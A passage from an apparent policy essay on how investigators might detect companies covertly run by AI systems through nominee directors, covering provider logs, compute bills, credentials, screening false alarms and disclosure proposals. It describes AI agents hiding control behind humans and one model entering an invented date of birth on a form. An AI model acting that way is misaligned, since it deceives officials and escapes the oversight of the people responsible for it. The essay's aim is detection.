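| Travel and meetings | Lost | It does not invite investors to its house |
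| Personal spending | Lost | It has no mortgage or school fees |

The loss of these signs would hinder sanctions investigators more than liquidators. OFAC's cases about Kerimov's money relied on evidence about a nephew and visits to Kerimov, while liquidators depend mainly on the company's emails and bank statements.

If H is using the AI system as a tool and collecting the profits, the missing signs reappear. An investigator can therefore conclude very little from their absence. It might mean that no human is in control, that a human controller is careful and the search has not gone far enough, or that the director really does run the company.

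The signs marked as kept have a different weakness. They point to a hidden controller of some kind but don't show that it is software. When Example Trading's director cannot say why he changed suppliers, an investigator learns that he probably did not make the decision himself. For most purposes that is enough to justify looking further, but the investigator needs other records to find out who or what made it.

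### Logs, bills and passwords

An AI system that runs a company leaves some evidence that a human controller would not. The best may come from the model's provider, the business that sells access to the model, which may keep logs of what a customer's system sent to the model and what the model produced. At Example Trading, these logs could include the model's reasoning that the company should pay Northgate and leave the tax bill unpaid. They could also show whether H had typed an instruction that morning, which the email to the director would not show.

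An investigator would first have to know which provider to ask and have the legal power to ask it. The provider might be in another country, and it might have deleted the records by then. If someone had downloaded the model and was running it on their own computer, no provider would have a log, although the computer might contain one.

Computing also costs money. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of it in three days, or roughly $130 a day each, but spent only $360 on transactions in the real world. A bill of that size would be normal for a design studio or a software firm, but worth asking about if the company claims to trade in spare parts and have one part-time director. It is often more useful to ask who paid the bill, because an AI system that uses a paid service needs an account in somebody's name. If the company did not pay, the investigator can interview whoever did.

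Usage records can also show when work was done and how much. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business—and Lost $447* reports that one agent took in 320.7 million tokens (small pieces of text) in 24 hours and used its software tools 1,129 times. No part-time director does that much work in a day, but an honest company's assistant software might.

The third new source is credentials, meaning the passwords, access keys and verified accounts that the system uses to act. Bottleneck Labs gave its agent a bank account holding $250, a $100 payment card, an email address and a computer. Each business in the trial of 15 had an American bank account and a debit card. An investigator can ask who opened each account, with what identification, and who can still reset the password. The answers may identify a person who started the system, even one who says they no longer direct it.

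Identity checks on accounts work only where officials require them. Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a Swedish police website that did not ask for BankID, the electronic identification most Swedes use. Mona attached its own sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The police sent the sketch back for revision, but the application eventually succeeded, so the bad drawing did not lead anyone to refuse to deal with Mona.

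### Advice and obedience

The hardest mistake to avoid is confusing a board that takes advice from an AI system with one that obeys it. Many boards now take such advice. Bell cites a March 2025 survey in which 62.5% of British business leaders used AI in their work, about half of them only sometimes. In a survey of 638 American directors that year, 35% said their boards had made AI part of their oversight work. Directors reportedly use AI to help with decisions about investments, hiring, purchasing and prices, which an AI controller would also make.

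Evidence that software recommended a contract before the director signed it therefore proves almost nothing. The law on shadow directors gives no clear answer either, because its exception for professional advice was written for human advisers, and under *Deverell* a person's advice can count as an instruction if the board habitually follows it.

Suppose two company directors each receive 200 recommendations from an AI system in a year and follow 190 of them. The first asks the system to compare suppliers, reads the comparison and sometimes rings a customer before deciding. The ten recommendations she rejects include a large loan. The second receives recommendations that nobody asked for and usually signs within a minute. The ten he rejects are all about office cleaning. Only the first director seems to be running her company, even though both followed 95% of the recommendations.

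Counting only refusals can also make supervision look firmer than it is. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop, the AI chief executive refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Both agents also ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

Investigators would learn more by asking whether the director could stop using the system. The first director could cancel the subscription and choose suppliers herself. The second may not have the password or know who the provider is, and he would not know what to do if the emails stopped. Investigators can check much of this from the account records without having to establish what either director was thinking.

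Mistakes are also useful evidence. The baristas in Stockholm saw at once that they could not cook 120 eggs without a stove, and when Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, they explained that the eggs would probably explode. If a company director had approved that order and several others like it, investigators could fairly conclude that he was not reading what he approved. As the systems improve, they will make fewer such mistakes for investigators to find. A director whose software is nearly always right has little reason to overrule it. He may gradually stop checking it without ever deciding to hand over the company, so there may be no particular date on which the software took control.

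### Fifty thousand companies to find 95

Registrars might try to search for AI-run companies in bulk, as British tax investigators did for mini umbrella companies, but false alarms would be an even bigger problem than in searches for human fronts, because AI-run companies, if they exist, are probably much rarer. Suppose AI systems secretly control 100 of a country's 5 million companies. Even a very good program, which caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, would flag 95 companies correctly and about 50,000 wrongly.

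The test would correctly flag 95 companies, but it would also flag 1% of the 4,999,900 companies that no AI system controls, or 49,999. An AI system would control only about 0.19% of the 50,094 flagged companies. An investigator would have to examine more than 500 of them, on average, to find one that an AI system controls. At two hours each, examining them all would take about 100,000 hours.

Making the program more sensitive would hardly help, because it would raise just as many false alarms even if it caught all 100. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag no more than about one honest company in 53,000. Such a low rate is very unlikely when so many honest companies use AI for their emails and accounts.

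The same program would be far more useful on a shorter list. Suppose liquidators and banks refer 1,000 companies whose directors cannot explain their own decisions, and 10 of these are secretly controlled by AI systems. The program would correctly flag nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about ten of the other 990, so roughly half its flags would be right. It therefore makes more sense to look first for ordinary signs of a front, and then ask whether an AI system is behind it.

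All these figures are invented. Nobody can measure the real ones yet, because there are no confirmed covert cases on which to test a program. Researchers could use records from the open trials instead, but a program trained on Luna and Mona might learn to recognise Andon Labs' experiments and miss a system set up differently.

### Making such companies easier to find

One proposal is to give AI agents identifiers, so that a bank or registrar could see that it was dealing with software and who was responsible for it. The certificates that Arbel and colleagues propose for their algorithmic corporations would do something similar. The main objection is that the agents of greatest concern would not carry identifiers. An identifier could also point to the wrong person, because a nominee can register an agent as easily as they can register a company.

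The trials provide mixed evidence on whether agents would identify themselves if asked. In the trial of 15 businesses, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter an invented date of birth on a form, calling it "a false statement about identity", while Gemini 4 Neon entered one twice. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. A registrar could easily add a question to its form asking whether a human being is completing it. This would identify some agents, but Mona's emails to the licensing officials suggest that it would not identify them all.

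If most honest agents carried identifiers, an agent without one would look suspicious. Until then, a missing identifier would mean very little, so the benefits depend on governments or large platforms getting nearly everyone to use them.

Another proposal is for businesses that sell computing power or access to models to check their customers, much as banks are supposed to. They would record who was paying and who had authority over the account, and keep the records for investigators. This would make the logs and bills much easier to trace to a person. However, a customer could use a nominee here too, and the sellers might not check carefully, just as the formation agents offered companies to invented consultants without asking for identification.

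A rule limited to very large customers would also be of little use, because an agent that spends $130 a day is a small customer. Extending the checks to everyone who spends that much would cover huge numbers of ordinary businesses and give providers much private information about them. It would still miss people who run downloaded models on their own machines. The checks seem more useful for following up an existing suspicion than for raising a new one.

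The law could also require companies to disclose how they use AI. Reddy (2025), writing about Indian company law in *Corporate Boards*, recommends regular audits of the AI systems that boards use and fuller disclosure about them. Voluntary disclosure has been limited. Bell's researchers looked at the 21 largest Australian public companies in April 2026 and found that reporting on AI was not yet standard. A legal requirement would probably make large companies disclose more, and auditors could compare the disclosures with the computing bills. A company with a nominee director would file a false statement, though the falsehood might later be easier to prove than the control it concealed.

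After the AI agent Mona sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistakes, Willison argued that people who run these experiments should keep a human operator involved in any action that affects others. He is concerned about wasting the time of people who never agreed to take part. Applying this rule to filings and bank instructions would also create a record of who approved each one. But the approver may click "yes" every time, as Example Trading's director already does.

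The simplest proposal is to ask directors questions. A bank officer or registrar could ask Example Trading's director why the company dropped its Leeds supplier, who would decide whether to replace the van, and when he last refused a request. If he says that a client or consultant advises him, the officer could ask whether they have met and how he knows that the adviser is human. These questions require no new law or technical test, and would expose a human controller as readily as an AI one.

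A director interviewed about his company could learn his answers in advance, or the AI system could supply them during a video call. North Korea's IT workers have already paid Americans to attend interviews in their place. An in-person interview would be harder to fake, but officials could not interview the directors of 5 million companies. An honest director might also answer badly if he has just taken over or leaves the daily business to a good manager.

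Officials could reduce both problems by interviewing only directors whose companies had already raised some other doubt, and by asking for documents afterwards. A director who has delegated to a manager can bring the manager to meet officials, while Example Trading's director could give them only an email address.
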